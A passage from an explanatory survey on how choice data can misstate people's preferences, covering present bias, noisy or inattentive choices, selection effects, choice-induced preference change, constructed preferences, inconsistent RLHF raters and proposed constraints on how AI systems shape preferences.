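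Lack of cash may explain part of the change. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one set of choices, as someone short of money might. Of the 37 students who became less patient, 18 were in this group. A student who has just paid the rent may want $100 today much more than they did a month ago, without any change in how they weigh the present against the future.

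### Money shocks

In *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, Dean and Sautmann (2020) argue that choices between dated payments often measure a household's financial situation rather than its patience. For example, two households each receive 3 units of income now and 3 next period, can borrow without interest, and get logarithmic utility from spending. One gives both periods equal weight and spends 3 in each. The other gives the next period half as much weight as the present, so it borrows 1 and spends 4 now and 2 later. At these spending levels, each household values a small extra payment now exactly as much as the same payment later. Both would therefore delay a small payment in return for any small increase, and an experimenter would conclude that they were equally patient.

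If borrowing becomes more expensive as a household's savings fall, its choices between money now and money later will also respond to financial shocks. Dean and Sautmann studied 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali. Household members chose between amounts from 50 to 400 CFA francs today and 300 francs a week later, and repeated the choices in later weeks. Households chose less patiently after costly adverse events and more patiently when their income or savings were higher. A household that planned to wait for the larger payment but then had to replace stolen equipment could look present-biased for purely financial reasons.

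Averaging over many households does not fully solve the problem. In Dean and Sautmann's model, average choices reveal β and δ if households cannot borrow or save at all. Partial access to credit fits the Bamako data better. In that case, greater patience in choices between two future dates than in choices between today and next week is evidence of present bias, provided the economy is stable. But households can be present-biased without showing this pattern. The same shocks can undermine pricing out, especially when payments are large and the person has little cash, because the method depends on a steady value of money.

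Researchers also disagree about why Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found present bias in choices about work but little in choices about money. Strack and Taubinsky suggest that the value of money may change less from week to week than the burden of work does. Halevy points to the experiment's design, in which people made their advance choices about work in a laboratory and their later ones online.

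### Inferring β from ordinary records

Outside experiments, analysts usually have only records of what people did in various situations. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that such records alone cannot narrow down β and δ. They assume that people are sophisticated and have correct expectations, that the distribution of the noise is known, and that an anchor action has zero utility. Under these assumptions, for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces all the choice probabilities. These utilities may differ from period to period, so an analyst can explain the same record with present bias or with values that change over time.

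Economists narrow the possibilities with exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some feature of a situation affects future payoffs but not immediate ones. In the app, a discussion might follow the article only on some evenings. If the user enjoys reading equally on both kinds of evening, any difference in how often they read must come from how they value the next morning. Abbring and colleagues show that two such restrictions usually leave only a few possible pairs of β and δ, and often only one.

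Even then, the estimates are imprecise. Relative to the present, the next period has weight βδ. This is 0.72 whether β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 or β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8. The two pairs differ only in the weights they give later periods, which for the period after next are 0.648 and 0.576 respectively. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate βδ well but not β and δ separately. They recommend looking for actual preference reversals instead, although those have the problems Strack and Taubinsky describe.

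Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtains a single value for β, δ and the utilities by making a stronger assumption. The paper again assumes that people are sophisticated and have correct expectations, and that certain pairs of actions give equal immediate utility. It also assumes that each action has the same utility in every period, apart from the noise. The method can then use any shift in choices as the final period approaches to infer how people discount. But if a person's values were changing during that time, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to discounting.

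### What a known bias leaves uncertain

Skalse and Abate prove that the reward function remains ambiguous even when the analyst knows exactly how the person discounts. Their result covers both naive and sophisticated people who choose by a version of the logit rule. The analyst can recover the reward function only up to a form of potential shaping, which moves payoffs between periods without changing behavior. This ambiguity matters when a designer wants to know what the person would choose without the bias.

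For example, suppose the app's user gives the next day half the weight of the present. The designer knows this and also knows that the noise level is 1. Two accounts of the user's values fit the same behavior:

| | Reading tonight, compared with a clip | Benefit tomorrow | Value with present bias | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| Account 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

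Under both accounts, the user picks the article 38% of the time. Under the first, reading takes effort today and benefits the user tomorrow, and the user would usually choose it if they gave tomorrow its full weight. Under the second, the user likes clips more, and removing the bias would not change their choices. A designer who wanted to help the user overcome present bias would therefore not know whether to recommend the article, even after measuring the bias perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where people's actions affect what happens next, whenever the designer wants to replace the person's discounting with one that weighs the next period differently.

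## Changed values or changed noise, attention and selection

Present bias pulls choices toward immediate payoffs, while tiredness and distraction weaken the link between how much a person values each option and which one they pick. Under the logit rule, choices reveal only the gap in value between the options divided by the noise, so either a smaller gap or more noise can move a person's choices toward an even split.

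### When more noise is not enough

Suppose the share of articles falls from 80% to 30% instead of 60%. The log-odds then fall by 2.23, from 1.386 to −0.847. If there is no default, more noise can only move the share toward 50%, so noise alone cannot explain a fall to 30%. Either the value gap has reversed, because of changed values or beliefs, or something like a new layout has added a default of 2.23 toward clips.

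This argument fails if the layout favored clips from the start, because more noise moves the log-odds toward the default. Suppose the default toward clips has always been 2 and the user values articles more by 3.386. With a noise level of 1, the log-odds of picking articles are 3.386 − 2 = 1.386, and the user picks them 80% of the time. If the noise rises to 2.94, the log-odds fall to 3.386/2.94 − 2 = −0.85, and the share falls to 30%. Neither the user's values nor the layout changed, but a tired user more often takes whatever the layout favors. To rule out noise, the analyst would have to know that the original default toward clips was no larger than 0.85.

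A third option provides another check, because noise that rises equally in all choices shrinks every log-odds by the same factor. Suppose the user at first prefers both articles and podcasts to clips, each with log-odds of 1.386. If the log-odds for articles fall to 0.405 and those for podcasts stay at 1.386, a general rise in noise cannot be the cause. If both fall to 0.405, the user may be tired, or may have lost interest in articles and podcasts to the same degree.

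### When attention differs between comparisons

The podcast check assumes that the user is equally careful in every choice. Xing drops this assumption by letting attention differ between pairs of options in the earlier formula, where the log-odds equal a default plus attention times the value gap.

The model is based on rational inattention, the theory that people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out which option is better. A nearly even split between two options can mean that they are about equally good, or that they differ greatly but the difference is hard to notice. Xing mainly considers people who compare answers from AI systems. If one answer is fluent but subtly misleading, an even vote may only mean that many voters missed the problem.

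As described earlier, some set of defaults makes any values and any levels of attention fit the observed choices. The proof is a subtraction. If ℓ is the observed log-odds for options i and j, v_i and v_j are any values at all, and β is any level of attention, then the default

η = ℓ − β(v_i − v_j)

reproduces the data exactly. If the analyst knows that there are no defaults, attention can still absorb a lot. Setting β = ℓ/(v_i − v_j) for each pair fits any values that rank the more popular option of each pair higher. The choices then reveal which option in a pair the user prefers, but not by how much.

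A default can also reflect beliefs. Under rational inattention, someone who expects articles to be good will often pick one without checking. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, find that an analyst can learn very little from such people's choices when there are no exclusion restrictions and little known structure. With enough exclusion restrictions and known structure, the analyst can identify the systematic parts of people's payoffs and information costs, even without knowing their prior beliefs. But if people also differ in ways the analyst cannot observe, their prior beliefs cannot be identified unless the analyst assumes that those beliefs are close to the truth.

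### Every comparison right, the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can do more than obscure how strong a preference is. Xing's three-item example can be applied to an app that has no defaults and whose user values an essay at 2, a news report at 1 and a clip at 0.

| Choice | Value gap | Attention | Log-odds | How often the user picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay or news report | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
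| Essay or clip | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| News report or clip | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The user picks the better option most of the time in every pair. The analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model, the standard method for such data, which gives each item one score and applies the logit rule with the same noise to every pair. When each pair comes up equally often, the model ranks items by their total number of wins. In 100 choices from each pair, the essay wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and the news report wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. The model therefore ranks the news report first, with fitted scores of about 1.11 for the news report, 0.98 for the essay and 0 for the clip. More data would not correct the ranking, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

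The analyst could detect the problem by checking whether the log-odds add up. If each item has a single score, the log-odds for essay over report and report over clip should sum to those for essay over clip. Here the sum is 2.4, which would mean that the user picks the essay over the clip 92% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a steady pull toward familiar formats, for example, can produce log-odds that add up perfectly. The model's scores will then include that pull as part of each item's worth.

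Xing ran this check on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that did not add up accounted for 4.2% of their variation. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. A single score per model therefore cannot fully explain the votes, although the best set of scores comes close. The evidence is weaker if each tie counts as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). Uneven attention is one possible cause, but the votes also combine many people and many questions, which could produce the same misfit even if every voter paid full attention.

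The tilted-bar experiment described earlier is better evidence that defaults and attention affect choices, because the experimenters knew which bar was closer to the target. Each one-step increase in the true difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 1.14 on average, so an extra second of looking at one bar was associated with about the same change in the log-odds as four fifths of a step. But the task tested perception, and where people look may affect their preferences differently.

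### Attention that falls over time

Xing's model does not include time, so the following extension is an inference from the model that Xing did not test. Suppose in week 1 the user attends closely to every choice, with a multiplier of 2 for all three pairs. The user picks the essay over the report 88% of the time, the essay over the clip 98%, and the report over the clip 88%. The fitted scores are 4 for the essay, 2 for the report and 0 for the clip, which is the correct order.

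By week 10, the user is tired and no longer reads the first paragraphs of essays before choosing. Attention falls to the levels in the table for the two pairs that include the essay, and stays at 2 for the pair of the report and the clip. The fitted model now ranks the report above the essay. An analyst who compares the two weeks would conclude that the user has come to prefer news reports to essays, although the essay is still worth 2 to the user and the report is still worth 1.

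If attention had fallen by the same factor for every pair, the scores would have shrunk but kept their order. The analyst could also avoid the mistake by looking at direct choices between the essay and the report, since the user still picks the essay 60% of the time. But even these choices can reverse if the tired user also starts defaulting to whatever is at the top of the screen.

### Habits and stable differences between people

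Analysts often combine records from many people because each person makes too few choices to study alone. Stable differences between people can then look like changes within them. Suppose an app's users choose between an article and a video clip each day. Half pick an article 90% of the time, the other half pick one 10% of the time, and these rates never change. Of the users who pick an article on Monday, 82% pick an article again on Tuesday, compared with 18% of those who pick a clip on Monday. This gap arises because Monday's choice indicates which group a user probably belongs to, but it may look as if reading an article gives people a taste for articles.

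Economists use the term state dependence for a real effect of past choices on later ones, and heterogeneity for stable differences between people. In 1981, the economist James Heckman set out the problem of separating them. Two days of choices can't separate the two in this example, because identical users who repeat the previous day's choice 82% of the time would produce the same data.

A third day of choices can help distinguish stable differences from habit. Among users who pick an article on Monday and a clip on Tuesday, half will pick an article on Wednesday if the cause is stable differences, because these users are equally likely to come from either group. If the cause is a habit that depends only on the previous day, 18% will. But if habits can depend on everything a person has done before, identical people could produce any pattern of choices, including the one expected from stable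 differences. The analyst therefore has to assume a limit on either how far back habits reach or how people can differ.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, faced this problem with data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. They explain that in standard models, tastes vary widely between people, and earlier choices affect later ones only through a person's current state. Their own model has no separate taste parameter for each user and instead calculates a user's current preferences from everything the user has watched. Its predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with estimates from a randomized experiment. But a film someone watched may have changed their tastes or only revealed them, and the model treats both cases the same way. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested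 in how preferences evolve than in separating changed tastes from revealed ones.

If values can change freely, any series of choices by one person is consistent with the theory, so it cannot be tested on that person alone, as Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*. It can be tested on records of many people's choices, as in the earlier quiz example, if the menus people face do not affect their tastes. In an experiment on choices between lotteries, Kashaev and colleagues found that changing utilities could explain the participants' choices but fixed utilities could not. However, their model counts a mistake in judging an option's worth as a change in utility, so this result does not separate changed values from noise.

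A group's choices can also shift because its membership changes. Suppose 200 avid readers pick articles 95% of the time and 100 other users pick them 50% of the time, which gives an average of 80%. If 170 of the avid readers leave the app, the average falls to about 60%. This drop could be mistaken for a change in values. Following the same people in both weeks would avoid that error.

### What people had a chance to choose

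Even with a single user, the records may leave out what was on the screen. Suppose the user picks the article 80% of the time when the app offers both an article and a clip. In week 10, the app starts showing only clips on a quarter of visits. Articles then make up 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the user's picks. An analyst who sees only the picks could mistake this drop for a change in taste. With records of what the app showed, the analyst could leave out the visits without an article and find that the rate is still 80%.

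Researchers often don't know which options a person noticed. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, studied customers of an online wine shop. They treated a customer who had bought one category of wine but not another as preferring the first, although the customer may never have considered the second. To correct for this, they gave more weight to comparisons that were less likely to appear in the data, so a comparison with a 25% chance of appearing counted four times. The method assumes that the chance of considering a wine depends only on the wine's observed features, and that the chance of considering two wines is the product of their separate chances. A personalized recommender violates the first assumption because what it shows depends on data about each user.

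The Netflix data give a sense of how large such selection can be. A viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who gets no such recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this difference into three parts:

- 51.3% arises because the viewers who get the recommendation were already more likely to watch the title.
- 6.8% is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average viewer.
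- 41.9% arises because the recommendation has a larger effect on the viewers Netflix selects than on an average viewer.

Attributing the whole difference to the recommendation would therefore roughly double its estimated effect. These figures depend on the system's recommendations being as good as random among viewers and titles that look the same to it. They also do not measure lasting changes in taste, because the model treats a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's appeal, much like a default.

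### Whether people come to like what they choose

Psychologists spent decades on an experiment in which selection can look like a change in values. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two that they had rated similarly, and then rate the items again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Researchers call this pattern spreading, and they call the experimental design the free-choice paradigm. They usually attributed the pattern to cognitive dissonance. On this account, people feel uncomfortable about giving up something attractive, and they reduce the discomfort by coming to like it less and the chosen item more.

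Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that ratings of chosen and rejected options would move apart after a choice even if people's preferences never changed. It is enough that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and choices at least partly follow preferences. Suppose a person rates two posters 5, but one is really worth 6 to them and the other 4. They pick the better poster 80% of the time, and their second ratings are correct on average. The chosen poster's second rating then averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and the rejected poster's averages 4.4. The ratings move apart by 1.2 points because the person tends to choose the poster they had underrated.

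The same mistake can occur when researchers observe only choices. In an earlier experiment, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen reply that 50% is the wrong benchmark. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose that all six possible rankings are equally likely and that children always pick the sticker they prefer. If a child picks A over B, three rankings remain possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only ABC puts B above C. Children will therefore pick B over C one third of the time even if their preferences don't change.

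Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences always produce positive spreading under their assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in the proof in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015). In their counterexample, true values lie between 1 and 4, and ratings are never off by more than one point. If someone rates two items 0 and 5, the true values must be 1 and 4. On average, the second ratings will then differ by 3 instead of 5, so spreading will be negative if the person chose the higher-rated item. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also prove that, under a few mild assumptions, the bias is positive when the two items' first ratings are equal.

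They agree that the original design is flawed, but argue that decades of positive results remain informative because the bias can go in either direction. This defense is weak for the typical experiment, which uses items with similar ratings because dissonance theory predicts the strongest effect for them. In their simulations, the bias is also most likely to be positive for such items.

Researchers had also found more spreading after difficult choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same pattern in simulations of people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. A choice between two equally rated items adds much more information about a person's preferences than a choice between items with very different ratings, which is easy to predict.

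### The effect that remains

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen changed the order of the steps. They asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it, when their choice could no longer affect the ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 places in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

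In that study, participants had only a small chance of receiving the print they chose, which may have given them little reason to justify their choice. So Chen and Risen told 100 new participants that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came before the second ranking and by 0.94 when it came after (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have caused about half of the movement in this study, but it cannot have caused the rest.

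Other researchers used choices that could not reflect people's preferences. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants thought they were choosing between two vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. Existing preferences cannot explain the difference, because they did not influence which destinations participants "chose".

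Izuma and Murayama combined four adequately corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of studies with the traditional design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect. Choosing something therefore seems to make people rate it more highly, though by less than the traditional experiments indicated.

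A higher rating may still reflect a changed belief about one's tastes when the tastes themselves have not changed. People who think they chose a destination may conclude that they must have liked it. They may also have had no settled preference between two similar options until they had to choose in the experiment.

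## When there may be no settled preference to track

The explanations so far assume that people have definite preferences, even if their choices don't reveal them. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build a preference while answering a question because they had none to report. He repeats a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Applied to values, the first umpire's view is that they exist whether or not anyone reads them correctly. Slovic thinks the third umpire is closest to the truth when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgery.

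### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

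A safe bet and a long shot can each be worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and they chose the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. But 127 of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If choices and prices express the same values, the chosen bet should have the higher price. Slovic calls this requirement procedure invariance.

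Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain the reversals. Suppose a share p of students truly prefer the safe bet, and the chance of a slip is the same for everyone, though it may differ between choosing and pricing. The observed answers then imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. If p were one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

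This rules out random error that is equally likely in either direction, but not a consistent bias in one of the two tasks. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the odds. A person with settled values and this habit would show the same reversals.

Reversals also persisted with real payoffs and careful instructions. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone who traded on those answers would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for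 the safe bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about such a cycle, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average, Slovic reports that the long shot received the higher price 88% of the time, and 87% of the time among players who had chosen the safe bet. A player's choice therefore gave almost no information about which bet they would price higher.

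Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later looked for the source of the reversals by also offering people a sum of cash between their two prices. Suppose a person chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then offers a choice between the long shot and $5. If the person takes the $5, they priced the long shot too high by the standard of their own choices. In about 90% of reversals, people overpriced the long shot in this way or underpriced the safe bet. Only 10% came from choices that went in a circle. Overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Slovic points out that calling a bet "overpriced" does not mean that the choice, rather than the price, expresses the person's true preference.

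The disagreement extends beyond gambling. When people chose between two road safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick that program. A government that wanted to follow public preferences would choose a different program depending on which method it used.

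### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

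In a second experiment, 132 participants heard an unpleasant noise and then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. Some first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Within each group, though, people sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer. An analyst who saw only how prices rose with duration would think these people had well-defined tastes.

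Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. An arbitrary number, or anchor, leads them to a point in that range, and they then keep later answers consistent with the first. In one of their experiments, participants said how much they would want to be paid to listen to each of three noises. Before each answer they considered an offer, and the offers either rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or fell in the reverse order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 asked for 45. Consistent answers over time may therefore reflect the first question more than any earlier preference.

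Later studies found smaller effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014). The higher anchor raised the average price by 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71), compared with their estimate of 0.94 for the original. Uri, Joe and Leif replied on the blog Data Colada that the new results are entirely consistent with the old ones (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013). Maniadis and colleagues also warn that the two confidence intervals probably overlap, and they couldn't compare the results more closely because the original data are lost. Their experiment is too small to show that the effect is absent, but it gives little support for one as large as the original.

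Larger collections of studies give similar results. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, weaker than in the early work. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring is robust in classic judgment tasks but results for preferences have been inconsistent. Li and colleagues also found larger effects when the anchors were not random, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader review, reports reduced or null effects for random numbers. This weakens the case for constructed preferences. A number that is not random may tell people something about what a product usually costs, so its effect could come from a changed belief. The effect is weakest for random numbers, which rule out that explanation.

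### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually explained the choice as readily as a real one, and some mentioned features that only the photograph they had rejected had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

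In later work, members of the same team asked people to choose again between the same faces, and people became more likely to choose the photograph they wrongly believed they had picked. The free-choice artifact cannot easily explain this, because the experimenter had given them the face they liked less. A different kind of selection might explain part of it, since people probably miss more swaps when they barely prefer one face, and weak preferences are also the most likely to flip on a second choice.

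These experiments show that people can give sincere reasons for a preference they never expressed, so such reasons are poor evidence that the preference existed beforehand. Preferences between strangers' faces may be unusually weak, however, so the experiments do not show that people would fail to notice a swapped career or spouse.

### A hidden value and a missing one

In the earlier sections, several reward paths fit the same data, and the difficulty was finding the true one. If preferences are constructed, there may be no true path. The app's user may not value the article and the clip in any exact way until someone asks. Perhaps the article is worth between 1 less and 2 more than the clip, and the wording of the question determines where in that range the answer falls.

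The user's policy is still definite, because it includes how they would answer under each wording. But there may be no value gap that stays the same across wordings. In that case, neither unlimited data nor even a perfect record of the user's brain could recover one.

Behavior cannot prove that a person has no settled preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any fixed reward function can fit any set of reversals if the planner, which turns rewards into choices, reacts to wording in the right way. Della Lena and colleagues also show that people who are still learning their fixed tastes can look as if they are constructing them. The claim that people construct their preferences therefore depends on judging these alternatives less plausible.

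The difference matters for any model that treats preference as a hidden variable that changes over time. Suppose the app can label the same article either "in-depth" or "long". The user picks it over a clip 80% of the time under the first label and 60% under the second, and these rates never change. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405. If the designer switches from "in-depth" to "long" in week 5, a model that ignores labels will estimate a fall of 0.98 in the value gap.

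If the app instead picks a label at random each week, the label changes about half the time, and the estimated gap jumps by 0.98 whenever it does. Fitting a random-walk model of preferences would give a typical weekly step of about 0.69. Over 25 weeks, steps of that size would typically add up to about 3.5, enough to take the user from 80% articles to 11%, but the real user always stays between 60% and 80%.

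An analyst who recorded the labels can correct this by comparing only weeks with the same label, and will find no change. But the analyst still can't tell from the records whether the gap is really 1.386 and the word "long" puts the user off, or really 0.405 and "in-depth" makes the article more appealing. Keeping the question the same lets an analyst detect changes in how the user answers it, provided the effect of the wording stays the same and earlier answers don't influence later ones. The anchoring experiments give some reason to doubt the second condition.

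### Defenses of settled preferences

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but discover them through practice, feedback and incentives, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive. Some of the evidence on reversals supports this. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Incentives alone did not eliminate them. In 1979, Plott and David Grether listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to avoid them, but they still found reversals.

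Penalties for inconsistency may teach people to be consistent without helping them discover what they want. If people are discovering a preference, those who start from different anchors should end up with similar prices. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 53 students who bid in small groups for payments to hear the noise. Within each group, bids moved closer together over nine rounds. But groups that started with a 10-cent anchor showed no sign of converging with groups that started with a $1 anchor. The average payment per noise was 8 cents with the 10-cent anchor and 59 cents with the $1 anchor. The study was small, and nine rounds may be too few for people to discover a preference.

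Another defense is that broad values stay stable while judgments about particular options vary. In one of the noise experiments, students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, their numbers had no detectable effect. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people across cultures organize their values around a few lasting concerns, such as security, achievement and benevolence. This defense is plausible, but it doesn't help much with tracking. A user who has always valued both learning and rest could reasonably pick either the article or the clip, so those choices are weak evidence of whether the user's broader values have changed.

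One can also treat context as part of the reward function, which then gives a separate score to each combination of option and wording. An "in-depth" article and a "long" one become different options, and the user's values stay constant. This can fit any behavior, as can including the date in the description of a situation, so no reversal could count against the model. It also predicts nothing about a wording the user has not yet seen.

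Researchers can test whether preferences depend on context in a more limited way. Standard utility theory allows some reversals when people state the most they would pay for a bet, because paying changes the amounts they stand to win or lose, but it allows none when they state a selling price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found more of the predicted reversals with selling prices than with buying prices, which the theory does not explain.

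### Raters who disagree with themselves

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train one model to predict how people will rate answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether such ratings express preferences at all. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and call these answers non-attitudes.

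Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same short reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 large disagreements about exactly identical exchanges, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. Because all 44 cases were already inconsistent, we can't use them to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what someone could care about.

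A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Most ratings changed little with the wording, so settled views seem common even on this subject, but far from universal.

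The inconsistent ratings shifted the overall results instead of averaging out. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of the link may come from the rating scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't give very different ratings to the same request.

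Longer gaps between ratings make disagreement harder to interpret. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some of the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and most differences were between neighboring scores. The rater's taste may have changed, they may have been careless, or they may never have had an exact opinion. If agreement had been just as low after an hour, a change in taste would not be needed to explain the six-month result.

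### Governing how preferences form

If a question helps to create the preference it asks about, the person who designs the question has some responsibility for the result. Slovic quotes an earlier proposal that researchers who survey the public about environmental policy should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, helping people to build values they can defend. Kanwal and Tran's "constructive alignment" extends this idea to AI systems. They would regulate how a system influences people's preferences over time, using five constraints:

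- Inner coherence: the system should limit conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should approve of how it went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
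- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Constructive alignment separates beliefs from preferences, so in principle a recommender that truthfully informs its users does not count as having changed their values. But under this model, the system still has to infer a hidden preference state and a person's "true experienced well-being". It therefore has to track preferences that may not exist until it asks about them, and it faces the earlier problems of separating values from beliefs and noise.

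Bounded influence shows the difficulty. When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people act in the same situation with and without the system's influence. Testing the app's users on a standard screen would exclude the effects of the current layout, but not changes in what they believe about the articles. The measured influence may also depend on the label on that screen.

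Reflective endorsement faces a different problem, because the system may have shaped the person who gives approval. Bob, in the earlier example, would approve of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. Choice blindness suggests that people may also approve of outcomes they never chose. Bounded influence is meant to guard against such cases, but it can do so only if someone can measure the influence.

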